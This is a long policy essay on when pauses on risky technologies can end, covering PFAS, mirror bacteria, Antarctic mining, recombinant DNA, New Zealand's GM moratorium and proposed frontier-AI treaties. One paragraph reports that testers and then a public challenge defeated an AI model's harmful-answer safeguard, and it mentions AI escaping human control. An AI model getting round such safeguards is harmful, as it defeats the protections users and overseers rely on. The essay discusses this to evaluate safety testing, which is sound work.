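The governments that proposed the PFAS ban had a category based on chemical structure, and they adjusted it to fit the harm. Their definition, which follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also takes in a few subgroups that break down completely. As National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026) explains, the governments left those subgroups out because their concern was persistence. "Synthetic biology" is harder to repair in this way, as Kaebnick pointed out, because the technique does not give its products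 any common way of causing harm. (Categories of AI that depend on training compute raise a similar problem.)

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest example of a narrow class that scientists have judged dangerous before any member exists. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. In nearly all life, proteins consist mostly of "left-handed" amino acids, and most key sugars are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. The concern is about mirror bacteria that could sustain themselves and reproduce, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) specifies, and not about mirror molecules in general.

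According to the technical report that set off the current debate, quoted by IFLScience, a mirror bacterium on its own would behave just like its natural counterpart, but its interactions with natural organisms would be "profoundly altered". Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and microscopic predators that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it either, and existing antibiotics might not work. The result could be unstoppable infections in people, animals and plants, and irreversible ecological damage (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

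An international group of scientists published this warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Several had earlier regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, while Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Carnegie Endowment also judged that a halt would give up little benefit, which makes it easier to justify than halting a technology that people already want to use.

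These scientists could judge the class without examining individual designs because the reversed molecules both define it and create the danger. Its members would still differ in hardiness. A mirror bacterium would have fewer usable nutrients, since much of the food in nature is itself left- or right-handed. But some microbes live on nutrients that have no mirror form, such as carbon dioxide, and engineers could alter others to digest natural food. The October 2026 Straits Times commentary *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* therefore limits the warning to a "sufficiently robust" mirror bacterium. The claim is that some members of the class could be catastrophic, and a laboratory that had made a feeble one would presumably be much closer to making a hardy one.

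Scientists still disagree about parts of the evidence. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a Dr. Perrin thought the 2024 paper had said too little about the immune system's capacity to respond, the complexity of bacterial virulence, and the many drugs available. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has since run computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, though nobody has confirmed this in a laboratory. The evidence on immunity is less certain. The immune system uses certain sugars to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and different species already have these sugars in different mirror forms. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, adds that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium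 to infect cells.

Researchers can investigate much of this without making a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, told Ireland that with a laboratory and funding, it shouldn't be hard to check whether the immune system would detect one. His group has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life closer. If immune cells responded strongly to mirror molecules, the assessment of the whole class would change. In most pauses, by contrast, the best evidence about a technology comes from using it.

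Ireland reports that in 2025 people at the Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life until research has shown convincingly that it "would not pose severe risks". A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders ruled out funding work aimed at creating mirror life, but in February 2026 there was still no sign of a moratorium, and Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not put one in place. BBC Science Focus reported that in March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. According to kz24.news, the think tank RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent its creation anywhere, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the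 problem.

The Asilomar condition is strict, and the signatories did not specify in their statement who would decide whether it had been met. It is still easier to work towards than the 2004 demand for proof that GMOs are safe, because it concerns a short list of questions about immunity, drugs, predators and food. But a fully convincing demonstration might require making the organism, and then the condition could not be met safely.

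Even this small category has a disputed boundary, because people who agree entirely about mirror bacteria can still disagree about how many earlier steps to stop. One such step is making a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could produce mirror proteins, which may last longer in the body than ordinary ones and so make better drugs, but it would also bring mirror cells much closer. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. The Straits Times commentary supports limits on work aimed at mirror life, but not on useful mirror molecules.

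### PFAS as a group

The third premise has at least one exception, because the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) finished its work on PFAS. Its risk committee adopted its opinion in March 2026, and its committee for social and economic effects adopted its final opinion on 19 November. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the length of the process, which formally started in July 2021, at almost five and a half years. The first consultation brought in more than 5,600 comments, and the two documents that ECHA published in March totaled 1,675 pages.

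The risk committee found it scientifically justified to assess PFAS as a group because all of them are very persistent, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026), a summary by an environmental campaign group. The committee did not need a toxicity profile for every compound, because any PFAS that hardly breaks down builds up in the environment as long as factories keep emitting it. The committee also found that existing rules did not control emissions well enough, and that a full ban would generally reduce emissions more than a ban with exceptions.

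The committee had less evidence for fluoropolymers, which are PFAS with very large molecules. It acknowledged limited evidence that they move through the environment, build up in living things or have toxic effects. But making and disposing of fluoropolymers releases other PFAS, so the committee considered their whole life cycle and kept them in the group. That is a reasonable ground for regulating fluoropolymers, but a weaker one than a harmful property of the material itself, because it depends on how people make and discard them.

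The economic committee had more trouble, because the uses of PFAS have much less in common than the chemicals do. Ski wax and medical devices may contain similar compounds, but going without them would have very different costs. The committee supported a ban with exceptions for particular uses, and left three things open:

- Neither committee made a detailed evaluation of eight sectors that the governments had added in 2025, including printing, explosives and military uses. ECHA said that doing so would take significant time beyond 2026.
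- The economic committee thought further exceptions might be necessary but could not specify them, because of data gaps and the breadth of the proposal, as Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) explains.
- It supported extra emission controls for the exempt uses, but lacked the information to weigh their costs and benefits, according to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026).

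For the eight sectors, the committee recommended temporarily exempting every use until someone evaluates it, which let the committee give an opinion on the category without waiting for the last sector. BDI's lawyers argue that the law doesn't allow a ban on uses the committees have not examined, even with an exemption attached. They also object that companies seeking exemptions must supply detailed information on uses, emissions and alternatives, a burden they say REACH puts on the governments proposing the ban. The group approach does save effort this way, because regulators make one finding about the class and companies then do much of the case-by-case work. Whether that is lawful is a separate question, and by the beginning of December 2026 neither the European Commission nor the member states had decided on the restriction.

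The PFAS case shows that experts can complete a useful assessment of a very large category. The committees judged a shared hazard and then examined groups of uses, rather than producing 10,000 separate risk estimates. They could also draw on decades of experience with the chemicals, which stayed on sale throughout the process. Assessors of a new technology would have much less evidence.

### Assessing every member or establishing a method

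"Completing the assessment of a category" can mean assessing every member, or establishing a method for judging members, including ones that don't exist yet. The third premise is persuasive about the first task, since developers can keep adding members indefinitely, but it doesn't follow that nobody can establish such a method.

The flame retardant committee's task was to establish a method. Its plan begins by forming subclasses and looking for existing toxicity data, and then gives options for four situations:

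- If many members of a subclass have data and the results agree, the assessor can judge the whole subclass fairly easily.
- If no member has relevant data, the assessor can start with computer models, cell cultures and animals such as zebrafish, then choose one or more chemicals for fuller animal tests. Borrowing data from related chemicals or regrouping the members are also possible.
- If only one or two members have good data, the assessor can extrapolate from them, test more members, or make a policy decision to classify the subclass as potentially hazardous.
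- If the data conflict, the assessor can regroup the chemicals, investigate why the results differ, gather new data, or apply the most cautious finding to everyone in the subclass.

A plan like this can be finished, and a regulator can use it to decide how to handle a 162nd flame retardant. It still requires judgment because, as the committee said, treating a whole subclass as hazardous when one member is hazardous is a policy decision.

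Whether the plan is feasible depends heavily on how much evidence the regulator demands. If the commission accepted only traditional tests on whole animals, the work would need orders of magnitude more resources, and the National Academies committee thought that a class-based assessment of all the relevant chemicals would then be unlikely. People drafting a pause could make the same mistake by requiring evidence that would take too many resources to collect. The committee also called individual assessments of hundreds of chemicals "unrealistic". The complaint that an assessment would never end therefore applies to one-by-one review too, at least if the regulator has to clear a large backlog.

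The experts SYNENERGENE consulted on synthetic biology named much of what the method lacked. They wanted better ways to analyse organisms with many changes, standard tests for kill switches and other containment, and sites where researchers could run field trials safely. Anyone can check whether a test standard or a trial site exists. Gene drives may be an exception, because a realistic trial could be hard to distinguish from a release. A method can go out of date as developers invent new kinds of organism, so it would still need revising after a pause ended.

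### Effects that no single file shows

The fourth premise, that such a pause amounts to a ban, holds only if the pause depends on an assessment that nobody can finish. SYNENERGENE calls a moratorium "conditional and temporary" when it comes with specific requests for experiments and risk research. The US government lifted a pause of roughly this kind, on funding for certain virus experiments, after commissioning an assessment and writing a review procedure. But even a moratorium that could be ended might last for decades if nobody pays for the research needed to end it, and the same experts complained that risk studies received little money compared with the development of new technology.

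Supporters of a pause also use the second premise to argue against case-by-case review. If the members of a category vary so much, a reviewer who sees one at a time will miss their combined effect. For example, 100 factories around a lake might each apply to release one kilogram a year of a chemical that never breaks down. Each application describes an amount that may well be harmless. If all are approved, the lake will have received 2,000 kilograms after 20 years, but none of the applications will show that total.

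The National Academies committee says that chemical-by-chemical assessment often ignores cumulative exposure. It also says that regulators typically treat chemicals with too little data as if they were not hazardous, and that manufacturers often replace a hazardous chemical with an untested one. A regulator could therefore make a defensible decision about each chemical while total exposure went up.

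The limits in the PFAS proposal show one way to deal with this. The risk committee's version would ban the sale of any product containing at least 25 parts per billion of a single PFAS, or at least 250 parts per billion of PFAS in total. Both limits exclude PFAS with very large molecules, which have a separate limit. A product containing 11 of the covered PFAS at 24 parts per billion each would meet the first limit but exceed the second, with a total of 264.

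Another remedy is to review a whole programme before the individual projects. In the United States, federal agencies sometimes write one environmental impact statement for a programme, such as solar power on public land across several states, and a narrower review for each project later. In the first document, they can compare overall plans, rule out sensitive areas and estimate how much habitat the projects would take up together. They usually can't establish how a particular solar plant will affect the tortoises on its site, because nobody has designed the plant or surveyed the ground. Agencies don't treat this as a failure, since they leave those questions to the project reviews. But the estimate of combined effects can't be more reliable than the forecast of how many projects will follow.

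The reply about cumulative effects is strongest for things that persist, spread or interact, and weak for 50 laboratories keeping 50 harmless yeasts in sealed tanks. It doesn't show that a pause is the right answer, because a regulator could keep a running total or set an overall limit while still reviewing each case. But it does mean that opponents of a pause can't assume case-by-case review covers all the risk just because every project has been reviewed.

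The objection therefore succeeds against a pause on a category whose members share only a label, if the pause lasts until somebody has assessed every member or shown that the whole category is safe. The 2004 moratorium on GMOs was such a pause, at least on its stricter reading. The objection is much weaker when the members share a mechanism of harm, as mirror bacteria do, or when the pause ends once regulators have a working method for judging the members.

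## What a pause can be made to wait for

A pause can end once regulators have a method for judging new products. It can also wait for a study, a law, a low enough risk, agreement among experts, public consent, a date or a vote, or its drafters can leave the condition for someone else to write. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined many of these options for an AI treaty. He found that people who had proposed such treaties focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end.

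### Finished assessments and favourable ones

As with the headsets, a pause that lasts until a study is finished can end even if the findings are alarming, but if the study must be favourable, the pause may never end. Read literally, "until the risks have been assessed" requires only a finished study, though people may use the phrase to mean a favourable one.

Antarctic law contains a condition of the literal kind. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol. Before going ahead with anything likely to have more than a "minor or transitory" impact, such as building a runway, a government must prepare a full evaluation. This has to cover the alternatives, the unavoidable harm and the gaps in knowledge. The government then bases its decision on the evaluation and on "other relevant considerations",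 and the procedure does not require a favourable result. (A separate article does tell governments to modify, suspend or cancel activities whose effects conflict with the treaty's environmental principles.)

Ending a pause once a risk assessment is complete, whatever it finds, has some merit, because the requirement brings out information and nobody can extend the pause forever by demanding impossible proof. But a developer who writes the assessment could meet the requirement with a thin document, and the pause might end just as everyone learns that the danger is real. A completed assessment works better as a step before deciding whether to end the pause than as something that ends it automatically.

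### Rules and a regulator

The Madrid Protocol also has a ban that waits for rules. It prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources in Antarctica except scientific research. The prohibition continues unless a binding legal regime is in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether, and on what conditions, mining would be acceptable. Governments therefore have to agree on how to judge mining before the ban can end, but they don't have to show that mining is harmless.

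This condition is easy to check but hard to meet. Governments spent six years negotiating an Antarctic mining convention, which they concluded in 1988. It never took effect, because every state with a territorial claim in Antarctica had to join and some would not. Under the Madrid Protocol, a review conference could change the mining ban only if every state that had decision-making rights in 1991 ratified the change, so any one of them can keep the ban in place. That suits people who never want mining in Antarctica, but the same clause applied to a useful medical technology could delay it for generations.

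The opposite failure is a regulator that exists in law but can't do its job. A government could pass a law, appoint a director, leave the other posts empty and declare the pause over. Drafters can guard against this by specifying what the regulator must be able to do, such as examine 20 applications a year with its own laboratory staff. They also need to address what the rules contain, since weak rules could otherwise be enough to end the pause. If the new law forbids all the paused work without a licence, the pause becomes a ban with exceptions for licence holders.

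### A stated level of risk

A pause can last until the risk falls below a stated level, which is the condition most closely connected to the reason for pausing. The level has to be a number, such as one death a year per million users, because people can argue indefinitely about what is "acceptable". Often nobody can estimate the risk of a new technology in those terms, so drafters have to choose something measurable instead.

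AI companies already use conditions like this in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches a "critical risk threshold" and the company cannot mitigate the danger. The reviewers wanted more detail on how Meta would stop development.

A substitute measurement can also give false reassurance. Finke describes a test of a system designed to keep an AI model from producing harmful answers. Testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent about 3,000 hours attacking it. Many got harmful answers on some of the ten test cases, but none did on all ten. The developers then opened a public challenge, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A pause that waited until no tester could defeat all ten cases would have ended after the first round.

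Another substitute is a period without accidents. Finke considers this weak evidence, because the systems in use during a pause are less powerful than the ones it holds back. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident deliberately. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, so requiring none may be impossible in practice, and the drafters would have to choose a number they could tolerate.

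Setting the level extremely low brings back the problem of a pause that cannot end. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep restraints until there is a formal proof of safety or nearly everyone agrees. He works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he supports restraint in general. He objects that the world faces other dangers while it waits, so the decision should depend on how much safer each further year of delay makes the technology.

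### Experts and the public

If nobody can state a level of risk, drafters may ask experts for their judgment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make expert consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work one of the conditions for ending their treaty, as Finke reports. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended.)

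Anyone drafting such a condition has to decide who counts as an expert, how many dissenters to allow, and what to ask. Finke considers asking a council to estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. He expects governments to disagree with the answer. A government might, for example, worry more about unemployment than about losing control of AI, or be more willing to take risks than the council. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign the treaty.

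The council could instead judge a narrower question: whether anyone has solved each problem on a published list. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of unsolved problems in mathematics. Experts would find it easier to agree on whether a problem had been solved than on the probability of extinction. The difficulty would then be in writing the list, because people could solve everything on it and still face a danger that its writers had not thought of. Finke says none of his suggested technical conditions would be enough alone.

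Public consent is harder still to define. People on one island can vote on whether to allow modified mosquitoes there, but a technology that affects everyone has no local population to decide for itself, and polls may be the only way to measure consent. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries, so nobody could currently tell whether the world had consented. Poll results can also change with the wording of the question or recent news, so one favourable result would be a poor reason to end a pause permanently.

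People might also consent to a very risky product because it is convenient, or refuse a harmless one because they think it is wrong. Consent therefore makes sense as the condition for ending a pause if the pause exists to let people decide what they want, but a pause meant to prevent an accident should also require some evidence about accidents.

### Dates, votes and conditions written later

Everyone can tell whether a pause's end date has arrived, but its arrival is no evidence that the danger has passed. Finke adds that AI developers who expected a treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. The expiry date would also give lobbyists an obvious time to press governments.

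Drafters need to distinguish an expiry date from a review date, because people confuse the two. The Madrid Protocol lets any government with decision-making rights call a review conference after 50 years, from 2048. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* reports that the parties passed a resolution noting that the protocol does not expire in 2048. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*, the mining ban stays in force indefinitely unless the parties amend it.

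A vote is almost as easy to recognise as a date, and it lets people weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when the pause began. The voting rule matters a great deal because a simple majority may lift a pause after one election, while unanimity gives every member a veto. Developers cannot know what evidence would persuade the voters, and the 2025 proposal on engineered wild species has the same weakness.

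A single official or agency can have the same open-ended power. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty would let an international agency halt a training run, or a whole class of runs, until the agency considered it safe to proceed. The article doesn't specify what the agency would have to find before lifting the halt.

The last option is to pause now and write the conditions for ending the pause later. The advantage is that people may know more in three years than they do today. But governments would have to sign without knowing what would end the pause, and those who did not agree on a condition at the start may still disagree when the time comes to write one.

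In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Hahn replied in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the company had answered none of these questions, and that a pause without exit criteria is "merely a deferral". Hahn somewhat overstates Anthropic's proposal, since the company called for the option to pause and said it would expect to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But before anyone used it, they would need to answer his questions about what researchers must achieve and which institutions must exist.

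### Finke's criteria and grades

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, and that some other countries could still develop frontier AI, though with less capacity. The signatories would then raise the limit in stages. He calls the requirement for each increase a "relaxation condition" and a requirement for ending the agreement a "termination condition".

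He judges the conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether governments have dealt with the danger, even when people try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition holds, using evidence that all the signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each country keeps, including a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
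- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. By his reasoning, governments that feared AI less would care more about the last three.

| Condition, as graded by Finke | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
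|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

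"Preparedness" covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects. The table has no separate rows for a finished assessment or a working regulator, two of the conditions in the 2012 synthetic biology principles. On Finke's criteria, a finished assessment would probably rate high on verifiability and low on accuracy.

Some of the grades are doubtful. For an agreement with no condition, Finke grades precedent "medium" in his table but calls it low in the text. He grades the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, yet says it may be unclear whether an incident is attributable to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. Two governments could easily count the same year's incidents differently.

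The preparedness row is too broad for one set of grades. It includes approval by an expert council, mathematical guarantees, tests by paid attackers, and reports in which each government explains its plans for advanced AI. The row's grades of "high" accuracy and "medium" verifiability don't fit the reports, because anyone can check whether a government has filed one, but it may have little to do with the danger. They don't fit the council's approval either, because the council might assess the danger accurately in a way that outsiders can't check.

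Finke also looked at how nine treaties end, including agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. He found that none states criteria for ending the whole treaty. He presumably means criteria tied to the treaty's purpose, since the 1991 nuclear arms treaty START had a fixed term of 15 years. Most of the nine focus instead on how a country can leave before the purpose is achieved.

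The Madrid Protocol was not in his sample, and it does not contradict him, because its condition applies only to the mining ban, not the whole treaty. A pause on AI would likewise be one restriction that governments could lift while keeping the rest of a treaty, such as inspections. The protocol is therefore a closer precedent for a lifting condition than any of the nine, though nobody has met its condition yet.

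An agreement with no end date can still end. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union set no time limit on their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer comply either.

### Five years, then new conditions

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

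He based the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the signatories should have time to leave and stay ahead. Under Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It*, by contrast, a country that withdrew would remain subject to "Protective Actions" if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence.

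The table only partly supports this recommendation. Accuracy is Finke's most important criterion, and he marks it "N/A" for conditions written later, which is fair because nobody can grade a condition that doesn't exist yet. But the plan then depends on the new organisation producing accurate conditions within five years, on a problem that Finke calls open. Correcting the doubtful grades would not change this. Progress in preparedness has the best grade for accuracy either way, and Finke defers the details because he cannot specify how much progress is enough.

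The default is also a weakness. The agreement appears to end if the signatories agree on neither conditions nor an extension. A government that wants to resume development can therefore refuse every proposal, and the restrictions would then end without agreement that removing them was safe.

Governments may also abandon the agreement before the five years are up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead in AI. Both keep adding computer chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up faster in the second year than in the first, leaving its rival less time to respond. More monitoring can compensate for this until it costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, monitoring reaches that point after about 19 months, or 25.5 months if both countries continue verified safety research.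 Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 19 months to almost 32. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures are not forecasts, but anyone planning a five-year pause needs a reason to think that monitoring will stay affordable.

### The evidence problem

If a government banned every use of a new vaccine, including trials, until trials showed that it was safe, nobody could meet that condition. Most pauses have a milder version of this problem, because they can't end until somebody does research that the pause may have stopped. Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties in restraining AI. A pause meant to give alignment research more time has to allow that research, some of which requires working with actual AI systems.

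The usual reply is to exempt contained research. The Antarctic mining ban and the 2019 proposal on heritable genome editing both do this. The exemption solves the problem when researchers can study the possible harm on a small scale, but it has several limits.

A small experiment may not predict what happens at full size. Anthropic reports one in which AI agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If a pause had allowed only small models, the researchers might have believed they had nearly solved the problem.

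Some harms are also too rare to appear in a contained study. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 volunteers has about a 1 percent chance of including anyone it injures. Regulators would probably discover that injury only after the pause ends, which is a reason to keep monitoring then.

Research exempted from a pause can advance the technology the pause is meant to hold back. A geologist who maps a copper deposit in Antarctica for scientific reasons produces much of the information a mining company would want. The Antarctic Treaty requires advance notice of expeditions and free access to scientific observations, which makes secret prospecting less rewarding. Publishing everything would be a worse safeguard for AI or dangerous microbes, because the results themselves might help someone cause harm.

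Carlsmith prefers restraints that apply again at each new level of capability over a single long pause. Developers would have a realistic way to qualify for the next level and would produce evidence as they went along. This doesn't help if the very next step could be catastrophic, and Carlsmith accepts that a complete halt, even without a plan for ending it, might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme enough.

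### A test for a conditional pause

Most of these weaknesses come down to four questions, which anyone proposing a responsible conditional pause should be able to answer:

1. Can somebody meet the condition during the pause, using only the work that the pause allows?
2. Can people who disagree about the technology still agree on whether the condition holds?
3. Who decides?
4. What happens if the condition fails, or if the decider does nothing?

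To answer the first question, drafters need to compare the time the work will take with the time available. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a modelled example in which a leading AI developer would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the later risk under a chosen limit, but could pause for only 12 months before losing its lead. The developer would need a longer lead, faster research or an agreement with its rivals, because more careful drafting would not provide the missing time.

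The answer to the fourth question determines who benefits from delay. Companies have a reason to stall if the pause lapses when nobody decides, while opponents of the technology have one if it continues. The Madrid Protocol uses both defaults. Its mining ban continues if governments never agree on rules, but a government's plan for a single project cannot be delayed more than 15 months while other governments consider the draft evaluation.

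Suppose a company sells a gel that seals leaking water mains from the inside. Engineers worry that it sheds plastic particles into drinking water, and a member of parliament proposes banning all use of the gel "until science proves it safe and the public trusts it".

This pause fails on every question. It bans all use, including tests, so nobody can collect the data. The proposal sets no threshold for "safe" or "trusts", and it doesn't specify who decides or what happens if the answer never comes.

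A better version would let companies test the gel in ten closed loops of pipe that supply no homes. The pause would end if the drinking-water inspectorate found that the water in every loop stayed below a stated limit on particles per litre for 18 months. If the water exceeded the limit, the pause would continue, and the company could submit a new formula for the same test. If the inspectorate had published no finding after 30 months, parliament would have to vote within a year or the pause would lapse.

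Building the loops might take three months and analysing the results another three, so the whole test would take 24 months and leave six to spare. The inspectorate decides, anyone can compare its measurements with the limit, and each outcome has a stated consequence. The company could still try to wait out the time limit by withholding its results, so the rule should suspend the time limit whenever the company is late.

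The four questions do not cover whether the particle limit is low enough to protect people. Parliament would need health evidence to judge that. Eighteen months of testing also cannot show what the gel does after 20 years in a pipe, so the inspectorate should keep sampling tap water after the pause ends and have the power to stop further use.

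## How earlier conditional pauses ended

Governments and scientists have tried conditional pauses before, mostly in biology. Review procedures replaced the pauses on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1975, on releases of genetically modified organisms in New Zealand in 2003, and on American funding for risky virus research in 2017. By contrast, the whaling moratorium is still in force decades after its review was due, and a halt to tests of sterile seeds has no end date. In another case, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that the European Union had unlawfully delayed decisions on genetically modified crops.

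### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing "recombinant" DNA. They usually copied this DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried that an altered strain might spread and pass its new genes to other bacteria, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

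A committee of 11 scientists, several of whom worked with the technique themselves, answered in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In their letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- Giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such strains did not already carry, or combining resistance genes in ways not found in nature.
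- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

For experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully.

The deferral was to last until the hazards had been "better evaluated" or there were adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. Better containment could therefore end the pause even if nobody yet knew how dangerous the molecules were. The letter closes with a looser condition, that scientists wait for "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. The committee admitted that its concern rested on potential rather than demonstrated risk. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when a decision would come.

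Nobody had the power to enforce the deferral. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

About 150 scientists and some lawyers and other participants met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). They described four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used only bacteria that rigorous tests had shown could not grow outside the laboratory.

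The participants had not completed a risk assessment. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect those organisms. But participants had realised that they could improve containment by building weakened bacteria, which would make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The pause therefore ended on the second half of its condition, containment, and partly on the expectation that these strains would be developed, since the first were still in development.

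The pause also didn't end for all experiments. Scientists could resume work with animal viruses if they used weakened bacteria and moderate-risk laboratories. They could make established human pathogens resistant to useful antibiotics only under moderate or high containment. But the conference participants continued to defer experiments with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also began deferring experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the products might cause harm. In effect, they divided the original category, allowed most of it to resume and kept a smaller pause on the rest.

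The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, then modelled its guidelines on the Asilomar ones, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The scientists who wanted to do this research had written the condition for lifting the pause, judged whether it had been met and proposed the rules that followed. Their control over the process probably helps explain why they complied, but it is also a weakness, because outsiders might have interpreted the same limited evidence differently.

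### New Zealand, 2000 to 2003

New Zealand had two pauses in a row. In May 2000 the government set up a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, to report on genetic modification. While the commission worked, the main scientific and commercial organisations agreed not to apply for permission to release modified organisms or test them in the field. The New Zealand Gazette's *Voluntary moratorium discussed between government and persons involved, gm organisms* records the terms. This moratorium ran from 14 June 2000 to 31 August 2001 and had "no legal status or binding effect", but the government kept the option of legislating if anyone broke it. The environment minister could exempt a field test on several grounds, such as being needed to develop a medicine or the risk that delay would damage a substantial investment.

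New Zealand's first pause, a voluntary moratorium on genetic modification (GM), was due to end three months after the commission reported, whatever the commission recommended. The commissioners finished almost two months late, and the industry's own network offered to extend the moratorium until 31 October (New Zealand Government, *Voluntary GM moratorium extended*, 2001).

The inquiry included 12 weeks of formal hearings, 28 workshops with Māori participants, a telephone survey of 1,153 people and more than 10,000 public submissions, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. On 27 July 2001 the commissioners delivered 49 recommendations. They rejected both keeping the country free of all genetically modified material and allowing unrestricted use, and advised proceeding with caution. One recommendation was to create a "conditional release"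 approval. Under the existing law, the Environmental Risk Management Authority (ERMA) could not attach environmental controls to a release it approved.

The government then imposed a longer pause, which the commission had not recommended. The environment minister, Marian Hobbs, gave the reasons in a speech, *Genetic Modification Summit* (Hobbs, 2001). The commissioners had suggested that she take personal charge of the first application to release a modified crop. Ministers instead chose to stop ERMA from processing any release applications for two years, while officials rewrote the law and researchers studied subjects such as soil ecology and the economic effects. The pause exempted emergencies and medicines that directly benefited people or animals. Hobbs said that nobody had yet applied for a release under the existing law and that she expected no applications soon. The pause may therefore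 have stopped hardly any real projects, which would have made it easy to maintain.

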